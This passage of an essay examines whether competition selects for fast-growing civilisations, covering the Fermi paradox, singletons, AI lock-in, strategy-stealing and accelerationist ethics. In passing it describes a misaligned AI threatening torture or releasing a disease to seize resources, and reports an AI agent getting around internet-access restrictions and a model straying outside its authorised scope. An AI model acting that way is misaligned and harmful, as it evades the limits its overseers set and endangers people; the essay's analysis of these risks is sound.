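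Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern among cities needn't hold for a whole civilisation. Governments can learn from one another's crises, and when one society falls, others often absorb what it had, as the eastern Roman Empire carried on after the western one fell. The pattern isn't universal among cities either, since crime in Indian cities rises more slowly than population. The exponent comes mostly from comparing cities of different sizes, which doesn't show how one city changes as it grows. The world's population growth rate has more than halved since the 1960s, whereas the theory predicts that growth speeds up until the next crisis.

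More seriously, such an explanation has to hold for almost every civilisation. Jackson and Criado-Perez need only a small chance that a civilisation keeps growing, because one exception in the galaxy would be enough. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) similarly argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the puzzle almost unchanged.

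### Why silence is weak evidence

Sandberg and colleagues think there may be no puzzle to solve. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets with life, using a single best guess for each. Suppose there are nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The chance of a civilisation at any one star is then one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is only about 4 in 10^44.

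But nobody knows these factors that precisely. If each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the best guesses stay the same, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time because several factors are sometimes very small at once. When Sandberg and colleagues combined published estimates of the real factors in different ways, they got an average of 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy. But they also found about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

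How strongly silence counts against the convergence claim depends on how likely it is that nobody else has arisen nearby. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every civilisation expands until others can see it and that none does. Silence is certain if none expands, but if all do, there is silence only if nobody else has arisen nearby. If the chance of that is 10%, the silence should lower this person's confidence in universal expansion from 50% to about 9%. If it is 90%, confidence should fall only to about 47%.

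Both figures are based on the assumption that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence is evidence against loud, galaxy-wide civilisations but doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson's wildfire would also leave behind a region that looks mostly untouched. Either possibility would make the silence even weaker evidence. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how often life begins, which Sandberg and colleagues consider uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

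## Can coordination or a single dominant power stop selection for growth?

Hanson's settlers race through space because nobody has the authority to stop them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that competition could have equally bad results on Earth, and that only a single power above all the competitors could prevent them.

He describes two bad futures involving uploads, which are human minds copied into computers from detailed brain scans. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to buy skills than to keep them. An upload rents arithmetic from a specialist company, then language, then a module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the second future, the workers are still conscious, but jokes, friendship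 and art no longer help anyone compete, and the fittest way of life is endless repetitive work.

Bostrom thinks economies have grown faster than populations over the past two centuries for reasons that may not last. Most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and children take years to grow up. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly. If their numbers doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall by a factor of about 2,000 within a year.

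Play and art might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because an upload could prove its abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, but gives no evidence. Bostrom claims only that nobody has a strong reason to rule out either bad future, not that either is likely.

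### What a singleton would have to do

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. It could be a conventional world government, but Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also counts a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another.

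Bostrom argues that a singleton could not solve the problem just by preventing growth-maximising types from arising. Careful checking can prevent copying errors, but new types can also arise when minds learn or combine modules in new ways, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves as often as they could. He prefers to change which types succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. The tax could be small if the types grew at similar rates, as in the two-type calculation, where under 1% a year was enough.

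People who value such lives could also pay for them voluntarily, but Bostrom gives three reasons why that may not be enough. More productive competitors might rob these people or lobby for unfair laws. Their values, or their descendants' values, might change. Since everyone would benefit from knowing that good lives will continue, each person also has a reason to let others pay.

A single country couldn't solve the problem with its own tax. It would fall behind countries that let their most productive minds grow freely, so selection would continue among countries. A government that foresaw this might abandon the tax before falling behind.

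The singleton would also have to detect cheating very quickly. A hidden upload that doubled its numbers every day would have more than a billion copies after 30 days, so an annual census would be too late and inspectors would have to watch the computers. Cheating would be even harder to stop in space, because a probe may be impossible to catch once it has left. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until this works reliably.

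Several independent powers might also stop selection for growth by treaty, since all of them could gain from ending a wasteful race. Rivals usually can't reach such agreements because they can't verify each other's strength or compliance, and can't bind their own future governments. Bostrom would call an alliance that overcame both problems a kind of singleton, so the distinction between a treaty and a singleton is partly a matter of definition.

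### Could AI make control last?

Governments have always lost control eventually, partly because rulers die, successors want different things and soldiers disobey. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence would remove these weaknesses. They think institutions run by AI could pursue fixed values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define "lock-in" as an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes.

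Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how this could work. A dominant power trains an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It then builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to that AI. It stores copies of the AI in many places and occasionally runs an original copy to check that the working versions haven't drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

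Preserving the text and the software is easier than giving the AI the right goal. Suppose each stored copy of a character has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance of an error is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 100 quadrillion. But if training gave the AI the wrong goal, perfect copying preserves that too. The attack on Hugging Face showed that developers can't yet rely on AI systems to stay within their instructions.

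The required stability is also far beyond anything in history. A government with a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year lasts 1,000 years on average. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 9.5 million.

MacAskill replies that a regime could become that secure in stages. It might be safe for 10 years, use them to make itself safe for the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The regime's prospects depend on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime will almost certainly lose power eventually, but because each period is twice as long as the last, it still has a 12% chance of surviving for 10 million years.

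These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows how the risk would change. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could shape the very long-term future.

MacAskill also describes how lock-in could happen without a single ruler. Two countries could build armies of AIs that are loyal to a treaty, and let each other inspect the AIs' internal workings to confirm that loyalty. This would deal with both usual obstacles to agreement, but it requires a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. Slow growers could then keep what they have, but the fastest growers would still take whatever nobody had claimed.

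### Growing first and spending later

All these proposals assume that people with humane values will lose an open competition. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He points out that somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people would keep a rival from taking everything else by first acquiring resources just as the rival does, or by joining with others to stop the rival, and would make people happy later. If they do this well, there is no reason for selection to favour the rival.

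Suppose that resources double every decade if their owner reinvests everything. A pure replicator's resources grow 1,024-fold in a century. Somebody who spends a tenth of his resources on good lives at the start of each decade ends the century with 357 times what he started with, or 35% as much as the replicator. After five centuries he has 0.5% as much. But if he follows the paperclip maker's schedule, reinvesting everything for five centuries and then spending it all on good lives instead of paperclips, he keeps up with the replicator until he starts spending.

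The same strategy could work in space. A self-copying probe has to carry a lot of equipment and information anyway, and instructions to create happy lives on arrival would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, a delay of about four days. Collisions and differences in the distance between stars would matter far more.

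The limits on cosmic expansion help here because they eventually end the race. Once nobody can reach any new galaxies, humane settlers can safely stop expanding and use their resources for other things. Some can stop earlier, because settlers far enough behind the frontier can no longer do anything to help it. If the reachable universe were infinite, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, so it would never be safe to stop.

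On this view, natural selection favours patience. Christiano expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then, or their successors. Blume and Easley's survival index is also higher for more patient agents, though it concerns consumption rather than altruism.

To explain why history looks so different, Christiano says that animals rarely plan towards distant goals, so they had to evolve direct urges to eat and breed. People plan better but can't pass on their values reliably. A charitable foundation, for example, can grow only by hiring staff, whose own values gradually change what it does. AI systems that planned well and copied their goals accurately would have neither problem.

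He also expects patience to favour altruism, because people who think about the distant future tend to express generous wishes for it. He guesses that a future based on everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps a tenth as good, by his standards, as one based on his own. The link between patience and altruism is the weakest part of his argument. People can express generous wishes about the distant future without giving anything up, and a fanatic who wants his religion to rule forever can be just as patient as an altruist, so selection for patience would preserve both.

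### Strategy-stealing

Christiano later applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that an AI with goals nobody wanted controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might hope to end up deciding how at least 99% of the universe's resources are used. Christiano credits the argument for this to Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 competitors in the same position. By symmetry, each should expect 1% of the total, so the humans should expect 99% between them.

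The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. Similarly, humans would copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, as long as they are as capable as the AI and want influence they could later use for any purpose.

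### Where this fails

Some values slow an agent's growth and can't be put off until growth ends, such as refusing to create miserable workers or insisting on keeping the Earth habitable. How far the agent falls behind depends heavily on how much these values slow it. Suppose they reduce its growth rate by a hundredth, from 2.3% a year to 2.277%. Over the roughly 1,330 years that such growth can last, a pure replicator that starts at the same size ends up with about 1.35 times as much. If they reduce the rate by a tenth, to 2.07%, the replicator ends up with 20 times as much.

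Even when patience succeeds, life during the race might look much like Bostrom's bad futures. Humane competitors would use mindless modules if those were more efficient, and would put off leisure for as long as their rivals did. This might last for centuries on Earth and for billions of years at the frontier in space.

Most people also want good lives for themselves and their children soon, and Christiano accepts that such impatient preferences would lose influence over time. His argument is therefore less reassuring to someone who values ordinary human enjoyment than to someone who cares mainly about total happiness in the universe.

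Copying errors can also destroy humane values, even without selection. If one in 1,000 successors loses these values in each generation and none regains them, 37% still have them after 1,000 generations, but only about one in 22,000 after 10,000. Keeping 99% through 10,000 generations would require an error rate of about one in a million. Bostrom suggests that an upload planning to change its own mind could first give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse the change if it went wrong.

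A commenter on Christiano's 2013 post objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future should be weak in the long run, unless it wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This exception is large because an AI could release a disease that kills people, and people could not do the same to the AI, which has no body to infect.

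Threats also undermine Taylor's symmetry, which requires the competitors to divide a fixed total. Suppose the humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has one, but the AI can credibly threaten to torture people, which the humans consider as bad as losing 30 units. They would be better off giving up anything less than 30, so the AI could end up with nearly 31% of the total. If the AI cares only about resources, the humans cannot threaten it as easily in return. They could refuse on principle ever to give in, which would remove the AI's reason to make threats only if it believed them.

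A singleton could help with several of these problems by punishing threats and checking that copies are accurate. Patient growth may therefore need some central enforcement to succeed, though much less than Bostrom proposes, since his singleton would decide which types prosper.

### The case against central control

Besides the loss of variety, Verdon objects to central control because governments can't observe a society in enough detail to steer it, and they rely on models too simple to predict what their rules will do. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also argues that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top affects everything below. Verdon prefers many small jurisdictions that compete for members and money. He expects them to converge on several workable forms of government, which is a much weaker kind of convergence than having one winner.

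He also argues that a static system will eventually do worse than one that adapts. That is a good reason for a country with rivals to avoid rigid planning. But a singleton has no rivals on Earth, so it could be badly run and still survive, unless it someday met a faster-growing civilisation from elsewhere.

Hanson's worry about stagnation is therefore more serious. He has argued that large systems, such as software and legal codes, become harder to change as they age, and that the usual remedy is replacement by a competitor. Bostrom acknowledges the problem. When one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it and reformers can point to places that do better, but none of this would be possible under a bad singleton.

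How dangerous this makes a singleton depends on whether bad governments spread. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical. With ten independent states, the chance that all of them do is one in 10 billion, while a singleton has a 10% chance of putting everyone under tyranny. But if tyrannies tend to conquer their neighbours, one may be enough to ruin the world, and the chance that at least one of the ten states becomes a tyranny is 65%. People who think competition rewards ruthlessness therefore have more reason to accept a singleton than people who think it rewards good government.

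MacAskill thinks a global dictator would probably be worse than an average person, because people who seek such power are more likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. A dictator who could design his subjects wouldn't need secret police, since he could make people who approved of him.

Lock-in could do harm even without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on children not fully sharing their parents' views, a difference that would disappear if parents could choose their children's values. A permanent constitution based on the values of most governments in 1700 would have protected slavery.

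Bostrom replies that a singleton could contain many different societies and step in only to protect its basic rules. This is the most attractive version of a singleton because it would prevent conquest and leave most questions open. But even a minimal singleton would have to be strong enough to defeat every challenger, and the people or machines in charge might come to want a larger role.

### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

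A change of policy at an AI company offers a small test of whether competitors can hold back without a singleton. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Bostrom predicted this kind of retreat for a country with strong rivals and values that put it at a disadvantage.

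In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

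On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor might make it easier to detect a company that broke a later agreement. But the accord, as press reports describe it, doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so signing it required little sacrifice.

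OpenAI gave up more on its own. By 25 September it had paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. So a company can hold back while a rival moves ahead, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, which could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits, and it will decide for itself when to resume.

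As of early October 2026, these efforts fall well short of what Bostrom thinks necessary. The accord covers six American companies. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November, but neither step restricts what their companies may build.

Even a binding agreement to slow growth would not by itself stop selection. If both growth rates in the two-type calculation were halved, the faster type would reach half of the total in about 930 years instead of 471. To change the outcome, people would have to use the extra time to change which types grow fastest or to make sure that the fastest growers have goals worth pursuing.

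## If growth did win, would that be good?

Resisting the fastest growers makes sense only if the world they would create is worse than the alternatives. Verdon thinks it would be better. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he combines a prediction with a moral claim:

1. Physics favours matter that captures more free energy and uses it to grow.
2. People should promote whatever physics favours.
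3. So people should help civilisation capture more free energy and grow.

The first premise is doubtful, because thermodynamics alone doesn't favour growth. Even if it were true, the conclusion would also need the second premise, which is a moral claim that no physical theory contains. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe "wills" that the nutrients in her body feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but the woman would still have good reason to want treatment.

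Verdon could reply that a tumour is a local accident and that the long-run trend is towards growth. But the universe's longest-run trend is towards having no free energy left, and nobody thinks people should hurry that along. Physics makes many things likely, so he needs a reason besides likelihood for favouring growth.

### Moore on Spencer

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining how. The British philosopher G. E. Moore made the classic application of this complaint to evolution in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticised Herbert Spencer, the Victorian thinker who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", for writing that people call conduct good when it is relatively more evolved. Moore answered that one can know something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "more evolved" and "good"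 meant the same thing, the question would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

Moore added that the fittest are only the fittest to survive, which needn't make them fit for any good purpose. Ten years earlier, the biologist Thomas Huxley had said that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest organisms might be lichens and microscopic algae.

A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be energy capture. But chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Verdon would need to show that energy capture explains why the things people already recognise as good or bad are so, such as why torture is wrong, and energy capture doesn't seem to explain this.

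Moore also noticed that Spencer was unclear about whether evolution defines what is good or is only a sign of it. Spencer said elsewhere that life is worth living only if it brings more pleasure than pain, so evolution would be good only as far as it makes lives more pleasant. Accelerationists have a better argument if they too treat growth as a sign of what is good. Since 1800, the world's energy use has risen about thirtyfold and life expectancy from about 30 years to over 70. That is good evidence in favor of growth that people direct and benefit from, but we can infer little from it about growth that no longer needs people. Anyone who relies on this evidence has also accepted that growth is good because of what it does for somebody.

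### Energy instead of happiness

Verdon would rather measure progress by the free energy that a civilisation captures than by how people feel. In his interview with Manifold, he calls pleasure and pain a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely an organism is to persist. Pain warns of danger, for instance, and a break-up hurts because it makes a person less likely to pass on genes or ideas. He treats captured free energy as a direct measure of persistence.

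Pain probably evolved as a warning, but that doesn't mean it matters only as a warning. A patient who has a tooth pulled under anaesthetic is much better off than one who has it pulled without anaesthetic, though no more likely to survive.

Verdon also warns that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines, addictive videos and drugs. Many philosophers agree that pleasure isn't all that matters. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and argued that most of us wouldn't plug in for life. But people in the machine would lack real friends and real achievements, and Verdon's measure doesn't count those either.

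The astronomer Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale makes this easy to check:

score = (log₁₀ of power in watts − 6) / 10

Humanity now uses 20 trillion watts, which puts it at 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. If better engines and insulation let everybody live as they do now on half the energy, the score would fall to 0.70. If automatic factories replaced everybody and used the same power, the score would stay at 0.73.

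Verdon doesn't seem to judge by energy alone. He says in the interview that suffering isn't objective in physics, yet he urges people not to cause unnecessary suffering on the way to the future. He also says he would rather die than allow a world government that used AI to control what everyone thinks. He expects such a government to stagnate, but presumably he would oppose it even if it captured energy very well.

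Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is a different argument, and it avoids Moore's objection because it appeals to something the listener already wants. He says that if you want your genes or ideas to have a place in the future, you should side with whatever is growing fast. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants descendants, whatever they are like. But Verdon accepts that a lineage that changes quickly loses its resemblance to the original, so the advice doesn't help a woman who wants her descendants to be kind if they drop kindness to keep up.

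### Land's case for intelligence

Land makes intelligence the goal, and Verdon's measure would at most be a by-product. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes his description of the view he opposes, on which values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". On that view, a mind gets its goals from somewhere else and uses its intelligence to serve them. Land thinks that intelligence supplies its own goal, which is to become more intelligent. His argument, put together from several blog posts, runs roughly like this:

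1. Every final goal in nature began as a means to something else, such as survival.
2. An intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal.
3. So the only final goal that lasts is the increase of intelligence.
4. Nobody can coherently rank another goal higher, because deciding what to rank higher already means trusting thought.
5. So people should want the most intelligent minds possible, whatever those minds then do.

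The first premise may be true, but where a goal came from doesn't determine what it is now. Parental love evolved because it helped parents spread their genes, but parents also love adopted children.

A defender of Land might say that intelligence is valuable in itself because it is useful for everything else. *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value* (Elliot 2005) discusses a similar inference by environmental ethicists, who think nature as a whole has value of its own because it gives rise to so much that is valuable. Critics have objected that usefulness is the wrong kind of basis for such value. The inference wouldn't help Land even if it works for nature, because it starts from other things that are good in themselves, and he denies that any such goals last.

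The second premise is also shaky. Intelligence uses up resources, and a mind that kept adding to it when it needed more ships or better armour would lose to one that built them. Sea squirts digest part of their own brains and still do well by evolution's standards. And if Christiano is right about patience, an agent with some other final goal can improve itself as fast as Land's ideal mind and pursue that goal later.

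Land defends the fourth premise with a story about Gandhi. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he is against killing. In Land's version, the pill would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that Gandhi would have to trust something more than intelligence to refuse this pill, and that he would need his intelligence to defend that choice.

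But Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or think about ethics for a few years first. It also isn't contradictory to use thought to decide against becoming more intelligent, just as a surgeon can conclude by thinking that she should stop thinking and operate.

At this point Land turns from who is right to who will win, and he expects the winner to be the side that puts thought first. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani defends his impolite tone by saying that one shouldn't be polite to a position that immunises itself against reasons. The charge seems fair here, because if victory settles the question, no argument about whether the victors deserved to win can count. In that case, Moore's objection to Spencer applies again.

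### Would intelligent minds share a goal?

Land's third step conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so having a pointless goal needn't make it less intelligent.

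The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which will be common. Minds that love paperclips might be possible but so bad at competing that almost none exist. So the orthogonality thesis and the convergence claim can both be true. But the orthogonality thesis does rule out the hope that sufficient intelligence alone will make a mind good, or make it want what Land wants.

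Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of the orthogonality thesis, that giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself. Jessica Taylor, whose symmetry argument Christiano used, rejects both this form and the opposite view, that all minds come to share one goal as they get smarter. She calls her own position the obliqueness thesis, and expects goals to shift as intelligence rises without all ending up the same.

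One of her reasons is that learning can undermine the concepts used to define a goal. A missionary who wants above all to save souls may come to believe that souls don't exist. He then has to decide what he wants instead, with no guidance from his old goal. Designers might try to translate an AI's goals whenever its picture of the world changes, but Taylor doubts that anyone has found a satisfactory way to do this.

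She also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. If one person thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would pay £10 to avoid a soaking, and another thinks it is 40% and would pay £5, each would pay up to £2 for an umbrella. An observer can't tell from this choice whether they differ in their beliefs or their values. If the two can't be told apart, it is unclear what it would mean for intelligence to improve a mind's beliefs without changing its values. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments.

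She argues against complete convergence by pointing out that two perfectly consistent reasoners can still want different things. She guesses that the truth is only about 3 degrees away from complete convergence, but admits it's unclear what this number measures.

Her position seems right about human beings, who do change their values when they think hard, though they often disagree afterwards. But her position gives little support to growth as a final goal. If all intelligent minds did converge, they might converge on kindness, and we can't tell which value it would be from the convergence alone. Taylor expects a friendly superintelligence and one built to maximize paperclips to behave alike for perhaps millions of years, because both would turn much of the Earth into computers and send probes across the galaxy.

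### Growth that benefits nobody

Some of the most successful replicators have terrible lives. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, because people eat them. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, fears something similar among future minds. He sees the central conflict in ethics as one between consciousness and pure replicators, which care only about copying themselves. Any intelligence needs computers or brains to do its work, and some of these might suffer. A pure replicator picks the most efficient system for each task, while an altruist also considers how the system feels, so sometimes picks a less efficient one.

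If the altruists were even slightly less efficient, they would eventually fall far behind, as in the two-type calculation. A society could reward altruism to make up the difference, but Gómez-Emilsson worries that it would then lose to a more efficient society. Bostrom has a similar worry about a tax in a single country.

He also sees reasons for hope. Much of the economy already consists of people paying for good experiences. The philosopher David Pearce expects that parents who can choose their children's genes will prefer cheerful children, so selection would make people happier. Such selection is breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and it lasts only while the parents have control.

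### Does consciousness help in competition?

The worst case would be the rich society Bostrom imagined in which nobody is conscious. The e/acc notes assume that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, and so predict that "zombie" intelligences will lose. If zombies won, that would still count as a success by Verdon's measure, so his optimism depends on the notes being right about consciousness.

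Evolution provides some evidence that consciousness is useful. William James argued in 1890 that if feelings had no effect on behaviour, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant. But consciousness may not help machines even if it helps animals, just as aeroplanes don't need feathers to fly.

The evidence from people is mixed. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. People learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection if the tone was still sounding when the puff came, but only those who had noticed it learned if the tone ended half a second or more before the puff. But Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) described a man who had lost all conscious sight after two strokes and could still walk down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

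Awareness seems to help people connect events across time, but the brain can do some surprisingly difficult tasks without it. These experiments test what people notice, so they can't show whether a machine that connected events in the same way would feel anything.

Whether growth winning would be good depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Functionalists think consciousness consists of certain kinds of information processing. If they are right and that processing is the most efficient way to do difficult work, competition will preserve consciousness. On the theories Gómez-Emilsson prefers, consciousness also depends on what a system is physically made of, so a chip might do everything a brain does and feel nothing. Consciousness would then survive competition only if the physical property behind it made computing more efficient. Gómez-Emilsson discusses Pearce's proposal that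 this property is quantum coherence, but admits that the proposal looks very unlikely because the brain is too hot.

AI systems already play chess and write essays, which people do consciously. If these systems feel nothing, consciousness isn't necessary for these tasks. But nobody has a reliable test for whether they feel anything, and the theories researchers would use to build one conflict.

Even if consciousness does help, it might survive in a form nobody would want. Gómez-Emilsson's best case is a universe in which only pleasant states make minds more efficient, so that even pure replicators would fill it with bliss by accident. In his worst case, only unpleasant states make minds more efficient. He thinks it much more likely that both kinds are useful for some tasks. Both seem useful in people. Those born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, and Clément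 Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward found that British call centre workers made more sales in the weeks when they were happier. But a machine could record damage without feeling pain and make sales without being happy.
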